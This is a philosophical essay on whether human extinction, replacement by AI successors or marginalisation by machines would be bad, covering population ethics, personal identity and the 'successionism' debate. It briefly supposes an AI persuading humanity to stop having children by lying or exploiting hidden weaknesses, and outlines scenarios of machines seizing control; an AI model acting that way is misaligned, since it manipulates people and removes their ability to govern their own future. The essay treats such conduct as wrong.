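# Judging a future in which technology ends or sidelines humanity

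## The outcomes being judged and the terms needed to judge them

Philosophers and novelists have asked since at least the early nineteenth century whether the end of humanity would be bad, and why. Work on artificial intelligence has also raised the questions of whether it would be bad if machines, or people remade by technology, replaced humanity, and whether it would be bad if humans survived but no longer had much say in what happens. Answers draw chiefly on the theory of what makes a life go well, population ethics (how to compare outcomes that contain different people, or different numbers of them) and the study of what a person is.

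People who build or pay for the technology now disagree about this in public. In 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped humans are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacing humans, according to the philosopher Émile P. Torres in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026).

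### Six cases

People who argue about "the end of humanity" often have different events in mind. The six cases below distinguish these events. In all of them, a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*. A successor is a being that humans made, or that descends from humans through technology, and that takes humanity's place. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

1. Something kills everyone, and nothing with welfare follows. Machines may go on running and even building, but there is no one left for whom anything goes well or badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a technologically advanced society of this sort, without a single conscious being in it.
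2. Something kills everyone, and flourishing successors follow. The successors need not be the killers. The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines an engineered pandemic that wipes out *Homo sapiens* through no fault of the AIs that outlive it.
3. People freely stop having children, and flourishing successors take over. Nobody dies early, and nobody forces or tricks anyone. The last humans live out their lives in good conditions, and after a century or so there are none.
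4. People gradually transform themselves. They replace organs, edit genes, put implants in their brains and perhaps at last move their minds onto computers, each step by choice, until no one alive belongs to *Homo sapiens*.
5. Humans live in comfort but decide little. Machines run the economy and the government and provide for everyone. Musk forecast something close to this in July 2026. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*, he expected humans to lose meaningful control in about ten years and to live on a "universal high income".
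6. Machines push humans aside, and humans grow poor. Nobody sets out to kill anyone. Human work stops earning a living wage, machines outbid people for land and energy, and the people who remain have less and less.

Comparing neighbouring cases helps to locate a disagreement. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in their aftermath, so anyone who ranks them differently must think that the successors count for something. Cases 2 and 3 have the same aftermath but differ in how humanity ends. Case 4 replaces the newcomers of Case 3 with altered versions of the people already there. People lose influence in both Case 5 and Case 6, but they are comfortable only in Case 5.

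Cases 2 and 3 stipulate that the successors are "flourishing," meaning that they have lives and that those lives go well. Whether any machine could meet that condition is a separate question, and one can judge Case 2 without believing that it could happen.

If human extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain, the first four cases all end in extinction, including Case 4, in which perhaps nobody has died. Cases 2 and 3 are replacement, since the successors are not the same individuals as the humans they displace. Case 4 is transformation. Cases 5 and 6 are marginalisation, in which humans survive but have little influence over the economy, politics or the direction of the future.

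### What "bad" can mean

Someone who calls one of these outcomes bad may mean that it is bad *for* someone, making that person's life go worse, or that it is bad overall, making the world worse whether or not anyone is there to mind. They may instead mean that it would be wrong to bring it about, which is a judgement about what people do, or only that they do not want it.

One of these can hold without another. If an asteroid brings about Case 1, the outcome is terrible for everyone alive, but nobody has done wrong. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five with the organs has arguably made the world better overall but has still acted wrongly. In Case 3 it is hard to find anyone who is worse off, yet many people would think the world had lost something. And a grandmother may hate the thought that her great-grandchildren will speak another language and still not believe that this harms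 or wrongs anyone.

This confusion also occurs in practice. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a gathering after a New York symposium on building a "worthy successor". A researcher from a large AI company said there that humans need not survive, since AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." He was saying what he can accept, and hinting at a view about what is good overall. His remark doesn't address whether human extinction would be bad for the people who died in it, or whether anyone would have the right to cause it.

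Calling something bad for a person is a claim about her welfare, and philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant rather than unpleasant experience. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The choice of theory can move an outcome from one case to another. A hedonist would put a world of machines that pursue goals but feel nothing under Case 1, because she sees no welfare in it. A desire theorist who thinks having a goal is enough for having a desire may have to put it under Case 2. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can also disagree about Case 5, because a hedonist may find no loss of pleasure, while an objective-list theorist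 who counts self-government as a good will find a loss.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while knocking down a cathedral may wrong the people who loved it but not the cathedral itself. A being can have moral status without belonging to humanity, as animals do, and Sauchelli allows that AI systems might come to deserve the same recognition even if they are not "some of us". Whether successors matter is therefore a separate question from whether they are human.

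Two views about how to compare outcomes recur in this report. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it has a larger sum $\sum_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the welfare of person $i$ and the sum covers everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist.

A small example shows how much these differ. Suppose eight billion people are alive, and a welfare level of 0 means a life with no net good for whoever lives it. In outcome A, the eight billion live at level 50 and nobody comes after them. In outcome B, they live at level 49, and eighty billion successors follow at level 50.

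- A contains 8 × 50 = 400 billion units of welfare.
- B contains 8 × 49 + 80 × 50 = 4,392 billion units.

On the total view, B is better because it contains about eleven times the welfare. On a person-affecting view, A cannot be worse than B, because the eight billion do better in A and the successors never exist in A, so A is worse for nobody. B may well be worse than A, because each of the eight billion loses a unit of welfare. Person-affecting theorists disagree about whether the successors in B benefit from existing, and those who think they do can weigh that benefit against the loss. Neither view settles which acts are right or wrong. A person can accept the total view as a ranking of outcomes and still deny that anyone may kill for the sake of a higher total.

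### Going extinct and being extinct

A person can fear dying without fearing being dead, or the reverse. Torres makes the same distinction for humanity. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any pain and early death it involves. Being extinct is the state of the world afterwards.

Torres then sorts views about human extinction by what their holders think of the second stage. If a line on a graph showed how bad a catastrophe had become as it killed more and more people, nearly everyone would agree that the line climbs with each death. They disagree about what the line does when the last person dies.

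Equivalence theorists think extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad, and that the absence of humans afterwards makes it no worse. If the process harms no one, as in Case 3, then nothing about the extinction is bad. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications.

Further-loss theorists think that being extinct is itself bad, whatever the process was like. They therefore assess both the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct, while equivalence theorists assess only the process. Further-loss theorists disagree widely about what the further loss consists of, and therefore about how large it is. Some think it is modest, and others think it is far worse than the billions of deaths that came before.

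Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Almost none of them treat this as a licence for murder. Most accept, like everyone else, that the process of going extinct can do harm, and they would allow only a voluntary ending. They can also prefer an empty world to this one without thinking an empty world would be good.

The classification fits Case 1 most neatly. When there are successors, a further-loss theorist has to specify what she feared losing. Case 2 may contain as many happy lives as anyone could want, but the successors cannot supply human singing. Whether successors could make up for the loss of humanity is a large, separate dispute. Cases 5 and 6 fall outside the classification because they involve no extinction.

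### Who counts as "human"

In 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said the question contained many others, and eventually answered yes. He immediately added that he wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, as *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts. Anyone who heard only the "yes" would have thought Thiel wanted to keep *Homo sapiens* as it is.

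The scholarly literature has the same problem. Bostrom defines an existential risk partly as a threat of "the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". A superintelligent AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth, so if it killed every human and survived, Earth-originating intelligent life would not have gone extinct. Bostrom's second clause covers permanent and drastic damage to the potential for desirable development, so he can still count the takeover as an existential catastrophe when what follows is worthless. But Case 2 stipulates that what follows is rather good, so it is not obvious that either clause applies.

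In their 2021 defence of longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including those that belong to another species or are non-biological. Toby Ord likewise extends "humanity" to new kinds of moral agents that humans may give rise to. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns proposes a narrower definition: "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing".

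| Who counts as human | Case 1: all killed, no welfare after | Case 2: all killed, successors flourish | Case 3: no more children, successors flourish | Case 4: gradual transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* only | Humanity ends | Humanity ends | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Ends, unless intelligent machines remain | Continues | Continues | Continues |
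| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Ends | Continues, if the successors count as descendants | Continues, if the successors count as descendants | Continues, if moral status is kept |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends once the bodies are no longer human |

Two people can therefore both say that humanity must not go extinct while one is trying to protect *Homo sapiens* and the other is trying to build its replacement.

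The wide definitions have a reasonable motive. Sauchelli imagines environmental damage leading our descendants to evolve into a new biological species that still speaks some of our languages and enjoys our books. Few people would call that our extinction, and Greaves has written that such a change would not in itself be cause for concern. But it is difficult to define "us" widely enough to include these descendants without also including dangerous AIs.

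Sauchelli approaches the question by asking what kind of thing each of us is. Animalists answer that we are human organisms, so a non-biological AI cannot be one of us, however clever or kind it is. An animalist can loosen the view to admit other biological species with the right ancestry, so that our evolved descendants count as some of us. But suppose people had to replace everything except their brains and nervous systems with artificial parts to survive, and the operation worked. Even the looser view implies that they went extinct, and Sauchelli suspects that many who worry about extinction would disagree.

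The rival answer is that we are minds, which persist over time through things like memory, intention and consciousness. On this view, ordinary AI systems could not count as "us" if consciousness requires living tissue. But if functionalists are right that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, some AIs might count, and we might not all be gone in a future where only they survive. Sauchelli is doubtful, mainly because he is not convinced that digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness.

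One can also doubt that being "the same kind of thing as us" makes something "one of us". A conscious visitor from another planet with memories and plans would seem to pass the functionalist test too, but hardly anyone would say that humanity had survived because the visitor had. The definition therefore has to include something about descent or shared history, which reopens the argument about which machines are descendants.

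Public disputes often depend on what counts as human extinction. In a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans could serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade, or could work out how to merge with it, which he presents as the way to survive. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* replies that uploaded people would be so different from biological ones that they would form a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* describes the outcome Altman considers good as the extinction of our species. Altman and his critics could agree on every physical detail of the uploading and still disagree about whether humanity had survived, partly because of a question about personal identity: whether the person who wakes up on the computer is the one who was uploaded.

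### The label "successionism"

Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by artificial successors would be good or should be welcomed. Vox uses the term "AI successionists" for people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humanity went extinct as a result.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that journalists who use the label mislead readers about who wants which future. Successionists would build new machines from scratch and let them displace us, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that and want transformed versions of themselves to supersede *Homo sapiens*. Readers who have heard only of successionists will assume that anyone who opposes them sides with the existing species. But a person who is horrified by Case 2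 can still be working towards Case 4.

Torres seems to be right about this much, although the Vox article did record the split. Some people at the New York gathering were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going, and others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind altogether. Torres also claims that those who want to transform humanity are pro-extinctionists too. The argument separates creating posthumans from replacing humanity with them. People who accept the first but reject the second hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence would fail in practice, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources that humans consume.

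That forecast may be fair, but someone who hopes for coexistence does not favour extinction just because they are too optimistic about coexistence. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the piece's examples, would probably never say publicly that the biological species should die out. "Pro-extinctionist" also fits Case 4 awkwardly, because a person who welcomes gradual transformation may be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear as a biological kind while believing that she and everyone she knows will survive the change.

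## The harm to people alive at the time

Almost everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, agrees that human extinction is bad at least to the extent that it makes people suffer or kills them early against their will. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children for the sake of the natural world, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". The Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged small groups to release engineered pathogens until nobody is left, is a rare exception.

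Eight billion deaths would be like destroying a city of a million people every day for almost twenty-two years. So a person can think that this harm is the only bad thing about extinction and still put preventing extinction ahead of almost everything else.

### Why equivalence theorists stop there

Equivalence theorists count only this harm, so they don't need a special moral concept for extinction. In their view, a catastrophe that kills everyone is bad in the same way as any other catastrophe, and it is the worst one possible because it has the most victims. If humanity ends because people choose not to have children, that isn't bad, because choosing to be childless isn't bad.

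The best-known argument for counting only this harm began as a defence of utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right or wrong according to their effects on happiness. Critics had said that utilitarians must want as many happy children as possible. Narveson (1967) replied in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that we have a moral reason to do something only if it changes how happy somebody is. Suppose ten people each have a happiness of 1, and a couple among them could have a child with a happiness of 2. The average would rise to about 1.09, but none of the ten would be happier. Narveson compares this to a king who tells his subjects that their happiness is about to rise because he is annexing a city of very cheerful Martians. The subjects would be right to feel cheated, since they would be no happier than before.

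Narveson says it makes no sense to call a child happier as a result of being born, because she has no earlier or alternative state to compare with. He also thinks duties are conditional, in that if someone exists, we should treat that person in certain ways. Jones cannot fail to make his son happy if he has no son. But if the Smiths have a child who they know will be in constant pain, they have breached a duty, because the child is suffering and they could have prevented it. On his view, then, people can have a duty for the child's sake not to have a child, but never a duty for the child's sake to have one. Decades later, Narveson summed up his point as a commitment to making people happy and not to making happy people.

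He concluded, for humanity as a whole, that a universe with people in it is not morally better, as such, than one without them. We may prefer the one with people, but he thinks that preference is a matter of taste.

This argument depends on its starting point. Someone who thinks a happy life makes the world better, whether or not it makes anyone better off, can agree that the ten people gain nothing and that the child had no previous state, and still want the child to exist. Narveson's treatment of misery also makes his view somewhat harder to defend. He grants that if birth cannot make a child happier, it cannot make a child more miserable either, yet he counts the misery as a reason against having her. He derives this from the logical form of the duty to relieve suffering. He notes that, by the same logic, a duty to make everyone as happy as possible would forbid almost every birth, and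 he takes this as a reason to deny that such a duty exists.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar place by asking which acts are wrong. She uses contractualism, a theory due to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people who could have lived never would.
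2. Reasoning beings and their civilisation would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. Living through it, or expecting it, would do people psychological damage.

Only the last two are grounds for rejecting a principle, because such grounds must be somebody's own. Finneron-Burns holds that people who never exist have no complaint, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself anyone's complaint. So if a principle allowed extinction only where it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

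Her critics reply that contractualism itself does not rule out complaints from merely possible people. If they are right, she has added the exclusion of these complaints to the theory and needs to defend it separately.

### Whether the date matters

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, doubted that it matters, from an impersonal standpoint, when humanity ends. Humanity will go extinct eventually, since the stars will go out, so some generation has to be the last, with its hopes and projects cut short. Delaying extinction changes which generation that is, but Lenman could see "no very obvious difference" between one date and another.

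He thought people's dismay was reasonable from their point of view, like that of someone who had planned to have children and learns that they can't. It is likewise reasonable for a whole generation to want successors who will carry on what it cares about.

In *A good exit*, a paper on how our species should end, Handfield accepts much of this but finds an asymmetry in it. Suppose humanity could end in 2100 or in 2200. Waiting until 2200 is better for the people alive in 2100, because somebody carries on their projects, and it is worse for nobody. The people alive in 2200 suffer the misfortune of being last, but most of them would not have existed if humanity had ended in 2100. The same reasoning applies in 2200, so at every date there is a person-affecting reason to delay extinction. Handfield warns that how badly the extra generations might live counts for little in this reasoning.

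Cholbi argues that people who look at the future impersonally have at least as much reason to hope that humanity outlasts them as people who look at it from the standpoint of a particular generation. He thus disputes the idea that extinction can seem bad only from the latter standpoint.

Even if Lenman is right, the fact that humanity will end eventually does not excuse a catastrophe. His argument concerns when the species ends, and it does not address the harm to someone who dies at thirty. In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) distinguishes two ways humanity could end. If everyone were going to die within months, people would have good reason to be distressed, because they would lose much of the life they expected. If everyone stopped having children today, humanity would take 110 to 120 years to disappear, and no one would have to die early.

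### A painless, instant end

If a machine killed everyone on Earth in the same instant, without pain or warning, nobody would suffer. Would an equivalence theorist still count any harm?

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we are not around to experience it. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has to conclude that nothing about this ending is bad, which is hard to believe.

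The usual reply is the deprivation account, on which death harms people by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. Handfield adopts a version of it and cites a formula from the philosopher Ben Bradley. In simplified form, the value of a death for a person $S$ is

$$W_S(\text{with the death}) - W_S(\text{without it}),$$

where $W_S$ is the welfare in $S$'s whole life and the second term refers to the most similar course of events in which the death does not occur. Suppose each year of a woman's life is worth 50 units of welfare to her, and she would have lived to 80. If she dies at 30, her life contains 1,500 units where it would have contained 4,000, so her death costs her 2,500. She doesn't have to notice. If the eight billion people whom the machine kills would have lived another forty years on average, it takes 320 billion years of life from them.

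The formula compares two possible lives of the same person, such as the woman's shorter life and her longer one. It doesn't apply to a child who is never conceived, because that child has neither. Equivalence theorists can therefore call the painless killing of a sleeping person a great harm and still see no harm in the absence of later generations.

By ending humanity instantly, the machine would leave no one to grieve, whereas a disaster that killed half of humanity would leave four billion mourners. An equivalence theorist should count that in the machine's favour, though it would take an enormous amount of grief to outweigh four billion more deaths.

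### Being the last generation

Most ways of going extinct would give people time to realise what was happening. Torres (2025) holds in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind, not only in degree, from catastrophes that do not. An equivalence theorist can accept this as a claim about what the victims would go through. People in trouble comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world. People who knew humanity was ending would lose that comfort, and the hope that a child, a country or a piece of work would outlast them. Torres's "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis" is the claim that going extinct could bring this extra suffering. Mary Shelley had the idea in her 1826 novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator survives a plague that kills everyone else and finds the loneliness crushing.

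It isn't clear how much suffering to expect. The philosopher Ernest Partridge wrote that without the idea of posterity our lives would be "empty, bleak, pointless", and Samuel Scheffler thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we now value. Trisel thinks Partridge exaggerates. People can achieve most goals within a lifetime, such as graduating, marrying, traveling and writing books, and friendship and beauty don't depend on having a goal. He also doubts that someone who delivers the mail or nurses patients cares much about leaving a trace that lasts for thousands of years.

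Trisel makes a good case that the last people could still have lives worth living. But Torres's thesis is about how those people would feel, and they might despair even if they had no need to. Nobody has ever been in their position, so both Trisel and Torres are guessing.

The last generation would also have practical troubles. Once nobody is under seventy, there may be too few people able to grow food and staff hospitals. Narveson allowed that there might be a duty to have children in the rare case where the existing population would suffer unless it grew. Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that it would be better if humanity died out because no new people were created. Yet even Benatar thinks the final generation might be so miserable that creating some new people could be justified, so that humanity dies out gradually,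 which he calls phased extinction.

Benatar's proposal to taper the population is uncomfortable on his own terms, because it harms some people by creating them in order to spare others. It makes sense only if it leaves fewer people in misery at the end. Machines that could farm and nurse would remove much of the need for a taper, though they might not relieve the loneliness of the last people.

### Who could agree to it

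Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which something cuts people's lives short, from dying-extinction, in which people live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He thinks only dying-extinction could be morally acceptable.

A dying-extinction can still be forced. If someone secretly put a sterilising agent in the world's water, nobody would die early, but everyone who wanted children would have a serious complaint. People could also be deceived into it. Suppose an AI persuaded everyone on Earth that having children is wrong. If it used good arguments and people were free to disagree, equivalence theorists would probably not object to the result. If it lied, or exploited weaknesses that people didn't know they had, their agreement would be worthless. A reasonable test is whether people would stand by their choice after learning how the AI had changed their minds and hearing the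 best case on the other side. They would also need a real alternative, since a couple who want a child but can't afford a home have not freely chosen to be childless.

People can also end humanity without anyone agreeing to it. If women have an average of 1.4 children, and a stable population requires 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would then fall below 40,000 after thirty-one generations, or a little over nine hundred years. By some estimates, that is too few to keep the genetic variety a species needs. It isn't obvious that anyone had to consent to this outcome, since a person doesn't wrong her neighbours by not having children, even if they hope that humanity will go on.

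A vote to *make* people stop would be different. Suppose 90 per cent of adults voted for universal sterilisation, or for a painless death at midnight. The other 10 per cent would still have a complaint, because the majority has no right to give away their bodies or lives. Contractualists can explain this because they compare individuals' objections one at a time, so a mild preference doesn't become a strong objection just because many people share it. Even if every adult voted for death, small children could not agree to it.

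The people who build powerful AI have still less authority. The researcher at the New York gathering who was "okay with" human extinction "on the cosmic level" could at most accept it on his own behalf. Builders would normally be imposing a risk rather than a certainty, and we let people impose some risks on others, such as flying aeroplanes over houses. But those risks are tiny, and the people underneath can press their governments for stricter rules. If a company thinks its next system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, that is 80 million expected deaths, nearly all among people who do not work there and were not asked. A government licence would carry more weight than the company's own approval, but one country's government cannot consent for the rest of the world.

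### The four extinction cases

Cases 1 and 2, in which something kills everyone, are almost equally bad at this step because eight billion people lose the rest of their lives in both. In Case 2, the dying might take some comfort from knowing that flourishing successors will follow, or they might feel worse if the successors are the killers. An equivalence theorist would count either feeling. But the successors' later happiness does nothing for the dead and does not cancel the killing. Someone who holds the total view may think the aftermath outweighs the deaths, but she still has to count the deaths in full.

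In Case 3, people freely stop having children and live out their lives in good conditions. If the conditions really are good, and the last people are neither desperate nor alone, there is nothing bad to count at this step. That doesn't make the outcome good. The equivalence view itself implies only that a harmless extinction is not bad, and further-loss theorists may still object to it. If machines took over from us gently, that would rule out only this one kind of objection, though people who describe such a future sometimes write as if the gentleness settled the matter.

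The harm in Case 4, gradual transformation, depends on whether people survive the changes. People survive a hip replacement. But if moving a mind onto a computer creates a copy and destroys the original, each person who does it dies, perhaps decades early. They agreed to a procedure they expected to survive, which is not consent to death. The harm also depends on whether people could refuse. If employers would hire only people with brain implants, many would accept implants because they needed work, just as people accept bad jobs.

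### The objection from a wholly voluntary end

In a version of Case 3 without successors, the last people live long, contented lives and nobody comes after them. Equivalence theorists still find nothing bad in this, and many people think that shows their view is false. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with an individual's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

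Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds a reason to doubt that deaths are all that makes extinction bad. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them, which for an equivalence theorist matters only to the extent that the dying care about it.

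Equivalence theorists can reply that their verdict is correct. The voluntary ending is hard to imagine exactly as described, because we tend to picture empty playgrounds and a frightened last survivor. If the story includes these, the equivalence view already counts them. If it doesn't, equivalence theorists will ask who is worse off. Their opponents will answer that something can be a loss without being a loss to anyone, and little of the remaining disagreement is about the process.

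Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would have victims. In their view, it would wrong our forebears, who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. An Epicurean will deny that anyone can wrong the dead. Others may agree that we owe the dead something but doubt that we owe them this much. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could be free achieved that, and it would be strange if his death also obliged their descendants to keep having children for ever.

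## Whether a world without humans is worse, better or neither

Someone who sets aside the deaths and the suffering still has to decide what she thinks of the world afterwards. Assume for now that no successors arrive, so the cities stand empty and nobody builds anything in them again. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known test of what people think about such a world, near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes:

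1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people now alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100 per cent.

Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that peace is best and that the war with no survivors is worst. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the 1 per cent who survived could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who ever lives.

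With today's population, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the rest would add 80 million deaths. An equivalence theorist, who counts only the harm done in the process of extinction, should therefore find the difference between peace and the first war about ninety-nine times as large as the difference between 99 per cent and everyone. Parfit thought the second difference was larger, and anyone who agrees must think that more depended on the survivors than their own 80 million lives. He expected support from utilitarians, who would regret the lost happiness, and from people who care most about science, art and moral progress.

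### Adding up the lives that never happen

On the total view, every good life that never happens is a loss. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people are still to come if the population stays steady, people live about a hundred years, and humanity lasts ten million years, as a successful species might.

- If the eight billion people alive now lose forty years each, they lose $8 \times 10^{9} \times 40 = 3.2 \times 10^{11}$ years of life.
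- The 500 trillion future people would have had $5 \times 10^{14} \times 100 = 5 \times 10^{16}$ years of life.

The future lost through extinction is about 156,000 times as large as the loss to everyone alive. In Parfit's comparison, this makes the gap between 99 per cent and 100 per cent of people dying about 158,000 times as large as the gap between peace and 99 per cent dying.

That result assumes that the 80 million survivors would rebuild and go on to have the whole of Sagan's future. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the deaths of 99 per cent of people would already remove nine-tenths of the expected future. Even someone who holds the total view should then say that the gap between peace and 99 per cent dying is larger than the gap between 99 per cent dying and everyone dying.

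The figure of 156,000 also depends on humanity lasting a long time if it escaped this disaster. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who think extinction is likely should expect less from survival. If every century carried a one-in-six chance of extinction, humanity could expect to complete only about five more centuries. At five billion lives a century, that comes to $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ years of life, about eight times what the living would lose. The larger figure is right only if the danger fades, as Toby Ord expects. He thinks the present period of high risk will last at most a few centuries.

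The future years also have to be good. Parfit later wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen points out that this is much weaker than saying they will.

Henry Sidgwick could condemn a universal refusal to have children, even though nobody in that case dies early, because he accepted the total view. He argued as a utilitarian and assumed that humans are happier than other animals. His objection was to the loss of happiness, not of humanity for its own sake, so it gives someone who rejects the total view little reason to agree.

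Many people reject the view that only total wellbeing matters because it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

### How other population views change the result

On a person-affecting view, the absence of the 500 trillion possible future people does not count as a loss, because it makes nobody worse off. The death of everyone is then worse than the death of 99 per cent only because 80 million more people die early, unless one also holds that existing benefits a person. In that case, humanity's survival would benefit everyone born later, and the difference would be larger.

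Most people who don't count happy future lives when judging an outcome still count miserable ones, as Narveson did. On this view, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, adding a life that isn't worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding one that is worth living doesn't make it better. The asymmetry seems to favour extinction. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that if humanity goes on, some people will surely be miserable, and their misery will count against going on while everyone else's happiness won't count in favour of it.

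In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) replies that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for a happy life to be neutral. He illustrates his survey of population views, published two years later, with small populations. Suppose that one person exists, with a welfare of 5.

- Add two people with a welfare of 1 each. Both lives are worth living, so the asymmetry implies that the result is no worse.
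- Now change the newcomers' welfare from 1 and 1 to −1 and 5. One of them loses 2 and the other gains 4, which looks like an improvement.

So the world with welfare levels of 5, −1 and 5 is not worse than the world with one person at 5, even though it contains a life not worth living. John Broome noticed this feature of neutrality and called it "greedy", because neutral additions can offset bad things. He took it as a reason to reject neutrality. But anyone who keeps the asymmetry has to give up the idea that a bad thing plus a neutral thing always makes a bad thing, and Holtug's argument depends on that idea.

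The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, at an average level of 30. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people would live at 50, survival would raise the average to almost exactly 50, so extinction would be very bad. If they would live at 29, which is still a good life, survival would lower the average to about 29, so extinction would be better. Critics find it absurd that the average view makes the value of our future depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

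Critical-level views keep the sum but raise the bar for adding to it. They rank outcomes by

$$\sum_i (w_i - c),$$

where $w_i$ is the lifetime welfare of person $i$ and $c$ is the level at which an extra life makes no difference. Let a hundred good years be worth 100 units and set $c$ at 60. Each of Sagan's future people then adds 40 units instead of 100, and the future is still worth over 60,000 times what the living would lose. But if future lives were worth 55, each would subtract 5, and extinction would be better than a future in which everyone was glad to be alive. A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion at this price.

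| View | What is lost when the last 80 million die | When survival comes out worse |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Their remaining years and all later welfare | Later lives contain more bad than good |
| Person-affecting | Their remaining years | Going on harms people who exist or, given the asymmetry, creates too much misery |
| Average | Their remaining years and any later rise in the average | Later lives fall below the average so far |
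| Critical-level | Their remaining years and later welfare above the critical level | Later lives fall below the critical level on average |

### What else could be lost

Some further-loss theorists don't rely on the number of future people. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, thought humans are the only known creatures that can take responsibility for their actions. He called them a "foothold for a moral universe in the physical world" and concluded that our first duty is to make sure such beings go on existing.

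Jonas has to show that there *ought* to be responsible beings, not just that responsible beings ought to behave well. A fire brigade has duties because there are fires, but nobody would keep fires burning to preserve those duties. If there were no people, no responsibility would go unmet. A follower of Jonas might answer that animals would still suffer and nobody would be left who could decide to help them. But then the loss depends on what humans would do for animals, and their present treatment of animals is not encouraging.

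In a 2017 paper on the survival of humanity, Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to things with such value includes preserving them. Someone who loves a language has a reason to keep it alive but no reason to invent ten more. Similarly, Frick thinks we can have a reason to keep humanity going without having a reason to create as many happy people as we can. His argument requires humanity to have value beyond that of the people in it. Critics may also suspect that it simply reflects our attachment to what already exists.

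Frick accepts the asymmetry, and Mogensen shows that this causes trouble for him, because greedy neutrality can cancel out good things as well as bad ones. In the earlier example, one person has a welfare level of 5. By neutrality, adding a second person at 5 doesn't make the outcome better. But two people at 5 and 5 are better off overall than two people at 6 and 1, so 6 and 1 can't be better than the first person alone at 5 either, even though that person has gained a unit. The neutral lives of future people might cancel out the value of humanity's survival in the same way. Frick could then be right that humanity is precious and still be unable to conclude that its survival would be better overall.

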